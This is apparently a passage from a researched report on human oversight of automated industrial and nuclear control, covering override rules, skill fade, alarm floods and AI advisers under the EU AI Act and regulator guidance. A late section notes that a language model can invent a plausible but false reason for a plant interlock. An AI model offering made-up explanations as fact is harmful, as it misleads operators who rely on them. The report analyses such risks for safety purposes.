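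When one person decides, the total equals the operator's error rate, so letting operators override freely is worthwhile only where they err less often than the equipment. If the automatic system were wrong on 15 of the 100 occasions, banning overrides would produce 15 errors, while a single operator would still make ten. These comparisons treat both kinds of error as equally harmful. The case for a ban is stronger if a mistaken override might destroy the plant while a wrong automatic action would only damage it.

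The third row looks best, but it holds only if the two people judge independently. People in the same control room seldom do, because they see the same instruments and have usually discussed them. In one of the crews with a real leak, the reactor operator raised the possibility of safety injection because of the pressure reading, and the shift supervisor answered that no leak was causing it. A second opinion is more useful from someone who has not yet heard the crew's explanation, and most useful if that person also knows why the protection exists.

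### What American rules allow

American law permits some departures in an emergency. Operating companies must follow the conditions of their licences and technical specifications, which are binding limits on how they run the plant. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* proposed a rule to "clarify" that companies could depart from these requirements in an emergency. The NRC voted 5–0 to publish the proposal (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 1982).

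The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, part of the newer rules for commercial reactors, contained the same permission as of July 2026. A company may take "reasonable action" that departs from a licence condition or technical specification only if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". A senior operator, or at some plants an operator with a general licence, must approve the departure beforehand. For reactors under the older rules, a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may give this approval, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*.

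The word "apparent" means that operators are judged by what they could see at the time, even if investigators later find a permitted action that would have worked. The approval requirement provides a second opinion only if somebody other than the senior operator proposed the departure. Since the approver may be on shift in the control room, the crew does not have to telephone a manager while the plant gets worse. However, the approver has to judge whether a permitted action would protect people equally well, which is difficult without knowing what the limit was for.

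The newer rules distinguish plants that depend on human action to limit the effects of an accident from plants designed to do without it. Staffing requirements differ between the two, but for both kinds of plant the rules give someone the authority to approve an action the licence does not allow.

The rule applies only to the licence and the technical specifications, not to each step of a procedure, and it does not specify when a crew should override an interlock. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes a separate process by which the regulator's staff can decide not to enforce a limit when a breach is unexpected but temporary.

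Legal permission would not have helped the six crews that waited for a criterion before starting safety injection, because the caution in their procedure already left the decision to them. Only four of the eight crews in that scenario read the caution aloud, and when the instructor pointed it out afterwards, the crews did not think it applied. They had taken "degrade" to mean reaching a number in the procedure, whereas some crews at the other plant thought a much milder change was reason enough to consider acting. A company that wants its operators to use their judgement has to tell them so in terms they recognise and let them practise it in the simulator.

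## Whether people who rarely intervene can still do so

Permission to depart from a procedure helps only if operators can still run the plant themselves. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic argument that automation erodes this ability.

A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about supporting. They must also watch the automatic equipment and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find out what is wrong, and both fade without use. Watching requires sustained attention, which people cannot maintain when almost nothing happens. As automation improves, operators intervene less often and so get less practice. Bainbridge concluded that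 the most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training.

Suppose an automated plant needs someone to take over once every two years, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will take over about once every ten years. If the company makes the automation ten times more reliable, each crew will take over about once a century, and about three-quarters of operators will never experience a takeover in a 30-year career.

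The improvement may still be worthwhile. The original plant has 50 takeovers in a century, so if its practised crews mishandle 5 per cent of them, it has 2.5 accidents. The improved plant has five takeovers, so it has more accidents only if its crews mishandle more than half of them. They may well mishandle more than 5 per cent, because they are out of practice and the automation now deals with the easier cases. A company can reasonably accept this higher rate, provided its safety analysis does not assume that the crews are as skilled as before.

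### Which skills fade

An experienced operator who changes a plant's output by hand makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the target. With an inexperienced operator, it swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only watches the plant for years can become like an inexperienced one. For example, someone who has not controlled the level in a heated vessel by hand for years may open the outlet too far, see the level drop, and then close the outlet too far. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the corrections.

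Knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it, and classroom theory without practice doesn't replace it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

A takeover also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time to prepare.

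Bainbridge drew some of her examples from aircraft, and an experiment with airline pilots is a fairly direct test of her argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The results suggest that Bainbridge was more right about diagnosis than about manual control. This is a concern for control rooms, where diagnosis is the larger part of a takeover.

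A study of Polish doctors suggests that skills can fade within months, even in people who use them at work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting precancerous growths. Without the aid, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the patients. Doctors and pilots also practise far more often than an operator who takes over once in ten years, so these studies can't show how much skill a control room crew would lose.

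### Watching a plant that runs itself

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on laboratory studies of vigilance. In these studies, even highly motivated people could not watch a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour without missing things. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control makes the task harder by hiding faults as they develop. As scale builds up on the heated vessel's coil, the temperature loop compensates by opening the steam valve further. An operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the loop can no longer compensate. Andersson (2014), in *Representing human-automation challenges*, described automation more generally as an intermediary between people and process that can obscure how the plant achieves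 its functions. He proposed a matrix that sets out the process, the control system, the display and the knowledge operators need, so that designers can look for gaps.

Operators at nuclear plants were much less passive than the vigilance studies imply. In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) observed and interviewed operators during normal running at two plants. Both were in Canada, according to Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*. One had an older control room with almost entirely conventional instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer equipment. At both, monitoring was more like problem-solving than waiting for a rare signal. Much was changing on the panels, and the hard part was picking out what mattered.

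The operators therefore altered the control room to suit the work. They suppressed meaningless changes, made important readings stand out, and created information the designer had not provided. For example, an operator might leave the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to check it. At the heated vessel, an operator warming up a new batch could lower the 94 °C alarm to 88 °C, so that it sounds when the liquid is nearly hot enough. Roth and her colleagues called this "finishing the design", much as Rasmussen and Goodstein had described the operator's task in a disturbance. Altering the control room carries a similar risk, because the next shift may not know that someone lowered the alarm.

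The researchers then watched 11 operators for about 88 hours at a third, more automated plant. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes how these operators kept their own workload manageable. The computer-based control room also required them to know more about the interface. Operators had to find ways to get more from a wall of fixed instruments than the designer had provided, whereas on computer screens they had to choose what they needed at the moment from many displays.

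These studies show that operators do more than stare at a motionless dial, at least in nuclear plants during normal operation. They don't show how many abnormal readings the operators missed. The operators' methods also depended on knowing what to look for, and Bainbridge expected that knowledge to fade.

Quiet periods may still be a problem at night. For *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen had reactor operators rate their alertness and workload every 20 minutes on nine shifts, producing 560 pairs of ratings. Low alertness appeared only in the early morning, and Jensen concluded that keeping busy at that time helped operators stay alert. The link could also partly reflect sleepy operators putting off work that can wait.

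### Milford Haven

Plants rely on alarms to make up for operators' lapses of attention. This fails if too many alarms sound at once, as they did at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

A thunderstorm that morning disturbed several parts of the refinery. As staff restored production, a valve at the outlet of a distillation column stayed shut although the control system indicated that it was open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by its normal route. It eventually overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off waste gas, and a pipe there broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded. The operators had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

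In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarm priorities were little help because the designer had classed 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had assessed, screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would therefore not necessarily have prevented the accident. But the operators needed to know that liquid was entering the column and none was leaving, and a display of the mass balance could have shown them this at a glance.

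People also learn to ignore alarms when there are too many on ordinary days. On 25 September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, of which there were 300 to 400 a day. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during one earlier incident.

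EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The guide recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) describes how researchers checked the second figure. They used videos of operators in simulator training to estimate that responding to one alarm takes about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time, each has 480 seconds in ten minutes to respond to alarms, which is enough for just under ten.

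| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Work for one operator at 49 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA limit, steady operation | 1 | under 1 minute |
| EEMUA limit, after an upset | 10 | 8 minutes |
| Australian gas plant, ordinary day | 2 to 3 | about 2 minutes |
| Australian gas plant, earlier incident | about 120 | 1.6 hours |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 | 3.4 hours |

According to Human Factors 101, many hazardous plants would find these limits hard to meet. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that some companies would have to cut their alarms by a factor of ten, and that they struggle to do this without making operators less aware of the plant. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them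 less successful than expected, apparently because they took information away from operators.

The rules for a good alarm also suit events the designer foresaw. HSE wants every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time to carry it out. This is sensible for a high temperature in the vessel, but nobody can define the response to an unforeseen situation. A company that removes every alarm without a defined response may remove the only sign of a fault the designer never considered. It can avoid this by keeping the reading on a display without an alarm.

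### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Designers can automate a task to different degrees. A computer at the heated vessel might calculate the heat balance, recommend draining the vessel, or drain it unless the operator objects. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments comparing these degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the result as a trade-off. More automation improves performance and lowers workload while the system works, but performance drops further when the system fails, because people have lost track of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

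If the trade-off is general, designers should consider partial rather than full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They did not find it. Their doubts had grown over years of work at Norway's Halden reactor project, and their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists simulator studies of automation there going back to 1997. They would rather build knowledge from such studies than from what they call ["models of questionable predictive value"]. Wickens and colleagues replied that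 the study had not properly tested the effect because of weaknesses in the simulation and its measures.

The two results may differ because the people and tasks differed. A student in a laboratory often has one task and one aid, so when the aid fails, performance depends almost entirely on noticing the failure. In a nuclear control room, several people watch the plant, the automation does only part of the work, and the process gives other clues. Licensed operators can also use their years of training. Researchers could test this explanation by giving both groups the same tasks. The NRC has done something similar in its research on control room work, running three large experiments with novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

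Whether operators can intervene also depends on how the automation fails. They get a signal to take over when automation stops with a loud alarm, but not when an aid quietly gives a wrong answer. Experiments that use different kinds of failure may therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same degree of automation.

Finally, when few crews take part, failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. The nuclear simulator studies described earlier used between six and 11 crews. If researchers test ten crews under both conditions, they will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about seven times in ten. The laboratory experiments are good evidence that the trade-off can occur, but the Halden work is a good reason not to assume that it will be large in a real control room.

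*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, provides some further evidence for automation from a realistic railway signalling task. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This result does not contradict the lumberjack effect, because a disrupted timetable is not a failure of the automation.

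Neither side of the dispute has tested Bainbridge's main concern, which is what happens to operators' skills over years of supervising a plant. An experiment that lasts hours can show whether operators lose track of the plant during a shift, but it is too short to measure long-term changes in skill.

### Fewer people in the control room

Companies often use automation to run a plant with fewer operators, which leaves fewer people to share the work when the automation fails. Suppose one operator covers three units that each meet the EEMUA limit of ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset. The operator can keep up when upsets come one at a time. If a storm disturbs all three units together, as at Milford Haven, the operator has 30 alarms and about 25 minutes of work to do in ten minutes.

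Some sites have no operators present, so the people who monitor them remotely can't use some clues that were once available, such as the sound of the pump. The fourth edition of EEMUA's alarm system guidance, released in late 2024, includes new material on alarms for remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

In the NRC's simulator study of Finnish crews, the effect of crew size depended on the type of plant, so a crew large enough for one design may be too small for another. The advanced plant in that study had passive safety systems, which rely on forces such as gravity instead of pumps. These systems give a small crew more time to act, but they don't give it practice at intervening.

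### Practising for surprises

Bainbridge thought that some plants don't need a skilled person ready to take over. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the automatic equipment should do it. Where a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought it should not be built if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

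Bainbridge also wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously, and to warn operators when a variable moves in an unusual way, even if the controller is still compensating for it. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by a method and at a pace they can follow, which may be less efficient. She cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She did not favour making the automation fail on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

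Operators could maintain their manual skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Many companies would reject this, since they use automation because it does the job better than operators do. Operators could practise on a simulator instead. A crude simulator is good enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a close copy of the plant to learn fast and accurate reactions. To learn to diagnose faults that show up as changes over time, trainees need a simulator with changing readings, not just still pictures of the panel.

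Since a simulator can present only faults that somebody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

The simulator soon becomes an operator's main source of experience with emergencies. Suppose a crew spends five days a year in the simulator and handles four faults a day. In ten years it will deal with 200 simulated faults and, at the rate assumed earlier, one real takeover. Nearly all its experience of abnormal conditions will come from events its trainers thought of. The crew also expects faults in the simulator. A session in which nothing happens for hours would be a more realistic test, but managers may find it hard to justify the cost.

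The best evidence on whether diagnostic skill carries over to new faults comes from a small number of training experiments. In *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, Shepherd and colleagues (1977) trained three groups to identify faults from an instrument panel. One group also learned some theory of the plant, another learned rules for narrowing down where a fault could be, and the third learned neither. All three did about equally well on the faults they had practised. On new faults, the group that learned the rules did best, and the group that learned theory did no better than the group that learned neither.

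This supports Bainbridge's advice to teach strategies, since the skill transferred when people had learned a method of search. It also counts against the Risø argument that operators need the designer's knowledge, because knowing how the plant worked did not help here. The theory was brief, though, and the trainees had little practice applying it. They also only had to name the fault, and an operator couldn't use search rules to work out whether cold feed will cool the vessel or heat it.

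The evidence from professional crews is less direct. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis analysed 38 simulated emergencies and found that experienced crews can often reason well about an event designed to defeat their procedures. But the study did not compare crews with different training, so it can't show how much of this ability came from simulator training. In a review of research needs for nuclear safety, the National Academies said more study was needed on the effectiveness of different training regimes and of part-task simulators, which reproduce only some of an operator's work.

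A company could learn more from the training it already provides by randomly assigning its crews to one of two programmes, one that drills known faults and one that teaches search methods. A year later, it could test both groups on faults that neither had practised, chosen by someone outside the training department.

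## Human oversight of AI in control systems

In the examples so far, automatic equipment follows rules that an engineer wrote. The shutdown on the heated vessel acts at 98 °C because somebody chose that number and could once have explained why. Some companies now add equipment that uses a learned model. Engineers choose the task and the data, and a computer adjusts the numbers in the model until its outputs fit the data. The operator must supervise equipment whose detailed rules nobody wrote.

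### Advice and automatic action

Most documented uses of AI in control rooms are advisory. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), the American cyber security agency CISA and agencies from six other countries sorted established and potential uses by their distance from the equipment. Operational technology means the computers that control physical processes. Closest to the process, some modern controllers run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. In the control room, models alert the operator to early signs of equipment failure. At the level of a whole site, they predict maintenance needs or recommend actions. Companies typically use large language models, which generate text in response to a request, in their business offices.

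GridOptions, developed at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is one of the first AI advisers in a grid control room. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the tool offers operators several plans for preventing congestion over the next 24 hours, and they decide what to do. Congestion occurs when a line has to carry more power than it safely can. The paper describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage.

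Yokogawa reported that its learned model automatically controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in 2022, and that the operating company adopted it permanently the following year. Experienced operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the column. The model therefore took over work that had stayed with people because it was hard to specify, though the evidence comes from the model's vendor.

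Other projects keep AI away from the running system. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an assistant that operates simulation tools for grid engineers. Trainees could use it to explore how a grid behaves without first learning each tool, which might help where experienced operators have little time to teach.

A computer's advice can turn into automatic action without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to check a recommendation. If the computer issues 60 an hour, the operator can check only 15 and has to accept or ignore the other 45 without checking them.

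### The AI Act and the four premises

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, and on the deployer, the company that uses it. At a plant, the provider and deployer correspond roughly to the designer and the operating company. The duties for "high-risk" systems address many of the same issues as the Risø argument.

| Duty in the Act | Counterpart at a plant | What it leaves open |
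|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment before use (Article 43) | The commissioning test | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The designer's knowledge, passed to operators | Most of the reasons for the design |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Operators who understand the plant and may intervene | Whether they can do so in time |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Checks during the life of the plant | Errors that leave no trace in the data |

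Under Article 43, the provider of an infrastructure system carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment. The Act thus allows for a system's design to continue after approval, as the commissioning argument holds, but the provider has to describe the changes beforehand to avoid a new assessment. It can do this for regular retraining on new data, but hardly for a correction after an unforeseen event.

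The instructions under Article 13 must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its limits, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. An operator would need all of this. The Act also requires the provider to record its main design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and what the system is meant to optimise. But under Annex IV these belong in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. An operating company that wants to show them to its operators will have to ask for them in the contract.

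Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. It must also let them remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments kept the competence requirement, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

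An AI controller can meet the requirement to stop in a safe state only if such a state exists. An operator can safely switch off an AI controller on a heated vessel if an ordinary temperature loop takes over. But switching off one that is limiting the voltage on a strained grid might start a blackout.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. These data should reveal a gradual decline in performance, but they may not reveal bad advice that operators correct without reporting it, because the plant's records will then show only a disturbance that ended well. Rasmussen's accident review left out successful rescues for the same reason. A provider can capture these cases by having operators record each recommendation they reject and why.

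### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU set new start dates in July 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

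Annex III covers AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list refineries or chemical works. AI in their pressure equipment might qualify as a safety component of a product, but a model that only advises the operator of the heated vessel probably would not.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises draft European Commission guidelines that were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, an AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects people or equipment from physical harm and the authorities have designated the company using it as a "critical entity". The same software can therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another. According to Cuatrecasas, a law firm that also reviewed the draft, a system is not exempt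 just because a human makes the decisions.

The draft counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, along with a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. It excludes demand forecasts and a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline where separate safety systems stay in place.

It also excludes a tool that warns a grid control room of impending outages. The European Commission reasons that the tool does not act by itself and that a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning does not address outages that the tool fails to warn of. As Bainbridge would predict, operators may stop looking for developing faults once a tool does it for them, so the faults it misses may go unnoticed.

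The Commission's examples of excluded systems also include one that forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability, but finds no direct link to harm. In the Iberian blackout, however, the damage came through a series of indirect links. The Commission still has to set a limit, because almost any software at a grid company affects the supply indirectly, and treating all of it as high-risk would leave inspectors little time for each system.

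The amendment narrowed the term "safety component". According to White & Case, AI that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as one, provided that its failure creates no risk to health or safety. At the heated vessel, a model that saves steam by moving the setpoint between 88 °C and 92 °C can do little harm while the separate shutdown still acts at 98 °C. If the company later lets the same model adjust the shutdown limit, the model is no longer only optimising performance.

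Many high-risk systems may escape the Act because it covers those already in use before the deadline only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. Systems used by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who called the exemption "a loophole". Critics told Soares that it gives companies a reason to release risky systems before the deadline. The rule is also awkward for control rooms, because a company that substantially improves an old system takes on duties it could avoid by leaving the system alone.

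### What nuclear regulators and cyber agencies recommend

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States set out common principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They classify an AI system by how much harm its failure could do and how autonomously it acts. Where failure could be serious, they distinguish systems whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it, such as an AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system, from systems that leave too little time for verification, such as an AI control or protection algorithm. When there is too little time, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures.

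The regulators wrote that no method existed for calculating how often an AI component will fail, and that testing alone could not give significant assurance. The usual risk calculation therefore cannot be done for a shutdown system that consists of a learned model, because nobody could supply its failure rate.

Engineers can leave the conventional shutdown in place and assume that the AI will misbehave. If an AI temperature controller drives the vessel to its limit ten times a year, and the shutdown still fails once in 1,000 demands, the vessel overheats about once in 100 years. The figure of ten is a guess, but the company can count the real number each year and switch the AI off if that number is higher. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) favour placing conventional limits like this on what the AI can do. They also remind companies to use the simplest technology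 that does the job, which may not be AI.

Even an AI system far from the reactor can affect its safety. In the regulators' example, a model analyses maintenance data for the turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

CISA and its partners similarly advise infrastructure companies in general to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to make sure that every AI-assisted process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions, because the models can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, and recommend training them to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.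 They also want suppliers that learn an AI product can give improper advice to tell their customers.

They also recommend comparing the number of false warnings with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks a generator every day for signs of failure, and the generator fails once in ten years. If the model catches every failure but raises a false warning on 1 per cent of healthy days, the operator will see about 36 false warnings for each real one. Operators may learn to ignore the warnings even though the model is right on 99 per cent of days.

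Neither document is binding. The nuclear regulators described theirs as neither requirements nor guidance. In the month they published it, the NRC held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI, partly to prepare for safety reviews, according to the NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Experiments with AI support

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports on a study in which 47 participants dealt with upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Everyone had alarms, graphics and procedures on screen, but one group also had a box with suggestions from an AI. Before the alarm sounded, the box showed the root cause of the failure the AI predicted and a short version of the procedure to follow. Participants who agreed with a suggestion had to acknowledge it before acting. In the scenarios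 tested, AI support reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation.

A larger experiment, in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), had 92 participants in four groups of 23. The first group worked without alarm rationalisation (weeding out and ranking the alarms), while the fourth had the fullest support, including the AI. Comparing these two groups would not isolate the AI's value, since better alarms alone might explain a difference. Comparing groups that differ only in the AI is fairer, but with 23 people in each, researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about six times in ten.

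Most of the 92 participants were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25. Beginners may gain more from advice than operators who already know what to do, and may be less able to recognise bad advice. The results therefore apply better to training than to a control room with licensed staff.

Lower workload is welcome when the advice is right, but it may also mean that people have stopped checking. In the classic test of wrong advice, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simplified flight task, rather than a plant, with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave advice that contradicted the gauges, about two-thirds followed the advice, although they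 had learned that the gauges were reliable.

An aid can still be worthwhile at those rates. Suppose it gives correct advice in 95 of 100 disturbances, and operators follow all of the correct advice and two-thirds of the wrong advice. They make about three errors, all in the five disturbances where the advice is wrong, whereas operators who are right 85 per cent of the time without help would make 15 errors across the 100. But in those five disturbances, unaided operators would make fewer than one error on average. If those five are the unforeseen situations, the aid reduces errors overall but increases them in the worst cases.

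To test whether human oversight works, researchers need to include some wrong advice from the AI among the correct advice, but rarely enough that participants do not come to expect it. They also need to use professional crews and run enough sessions for the crews to develop trust in the AI.

### Where the comparison with a designer breaks down

The Risø argument is that designers should pass on their reasons, but there may be no such reasons behind a learned model's individual recommendations. Engineers can explain why they chose the data and the objective, but not necessarily why the model recommends opening a particular valve. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC contrast learned models with reactor logic circuits, which operators can memorise well enough to notice when one malfunctions. Some tools are designed to explain a model's outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are adequate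 for industrial control.

A language model adds a further danger because it can produce an explanation on request, even when nobody recorded the real reason. If an operator asks why the interlock on the heated vessel blocks the feed pump, the model may reply that the interlock prevents overfilling, because many interlocks do. An operator who mistakes this guess for the designer's reason is worse off than one who knows the reason is missing.

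The best reply is that operators do not need to know a model's reasons if they know its limits. Suppose a model learned to control the heated vessel from two years of records in which the temperature stayed between 85 °C and 95 °C and extra cold feed always lowered it. If the vessel is at 101 °C, the model will probably recommend more feed, which could destroy the vessel if the feed reacts at that temperature. Operators can see this problem without knowing how the model reached its recommendation, as long as the provider states that the records contain nothing above 95 °C and no shutdowns.

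The provider can also state the decision criteria, because an engineer had to specify what the computer should optimise, for example holding 90 °C with as little steam as possible. Such a specification is often more explicit than the criteria a human designer documents. In this example, it shows the operator that the model does not take protecting the vessel into account. Operators can also check a recommendation against the mass and energy balances, which apply to every plant, including those controlled by AI.

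This reply works for limits that somebody can state, such as a range for each reading. A new combination of ordinary readings is harder to recognise, as the stuck float showed. On real grids, readings may also be missing or wrong. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) warns that models for managing congestion remain vulnerable to input changes too small for a person to notice. A model may therefore fail while well within its stated limits.

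Learned models also change after approval. Suppose a company tests a model that advises operators on 3,000 simulated disturbances and finds no bad advice. If engineers retrain the model next month, that result doesn't apply to the new version. A computer can repeat the tests overnight, but the operators will still have to relearn when to trust the model. If the company freezes the model instead, its advice gets worse as the plant gradually moves away from the conditions in the training data.

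The third difference, speed, is smaller than it seems, because a conventional shutdown also acts without waiting for a person. Few people object to that, since engineers can test the shutdown and state exactly what it will do. They can't be as certain about fast AI control, which also acts without the operator. In the 22 seconds of the Iberian collapse, an operator could not have judged an AI system's actions any better than what the grid was doing. People can oversee such a system only beforehand, by deciding what it may do and which conventional device will limit it.

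Reverting to manual or conventional control also needs preparation. A conventional controller that stands idle while the AI runs the vessel can have an undetected fault, so it needs regular tests like any other safeguard.

The regulators describe an autonomous system as one that can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate, which is the work Rasmussen and Goodstein assigned to operators. A machine that takes over this work needs what Rasmussen and Goodstein said the operator needs, including the reasons for the feed interlock and the company's priorities, and two years of readings from normal running contain neither.

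### Whether oversight protects people or shifts blame

Some researchers doubt that putting a person in charge of an automated system achieves much beyond providing someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for failures over which the operator had little control. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the crew took much of the blame for misreading a panel that other people had designed.

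Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that they generally relied on people for tasks that people do badly, according to research, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then made flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted institutions to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. His findings may not fully apply to control rooms, because government officials may learn of a mistake only years later, if ever, while control room crews usually get feedback much sooner and can train on simulators.

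Others think oversight can work if companies meet certain conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four: the overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and suitable intentions. CISA is also fairly optimistic, and argues that involving operators helps catch errors and keeps the operators trained for emergencies.

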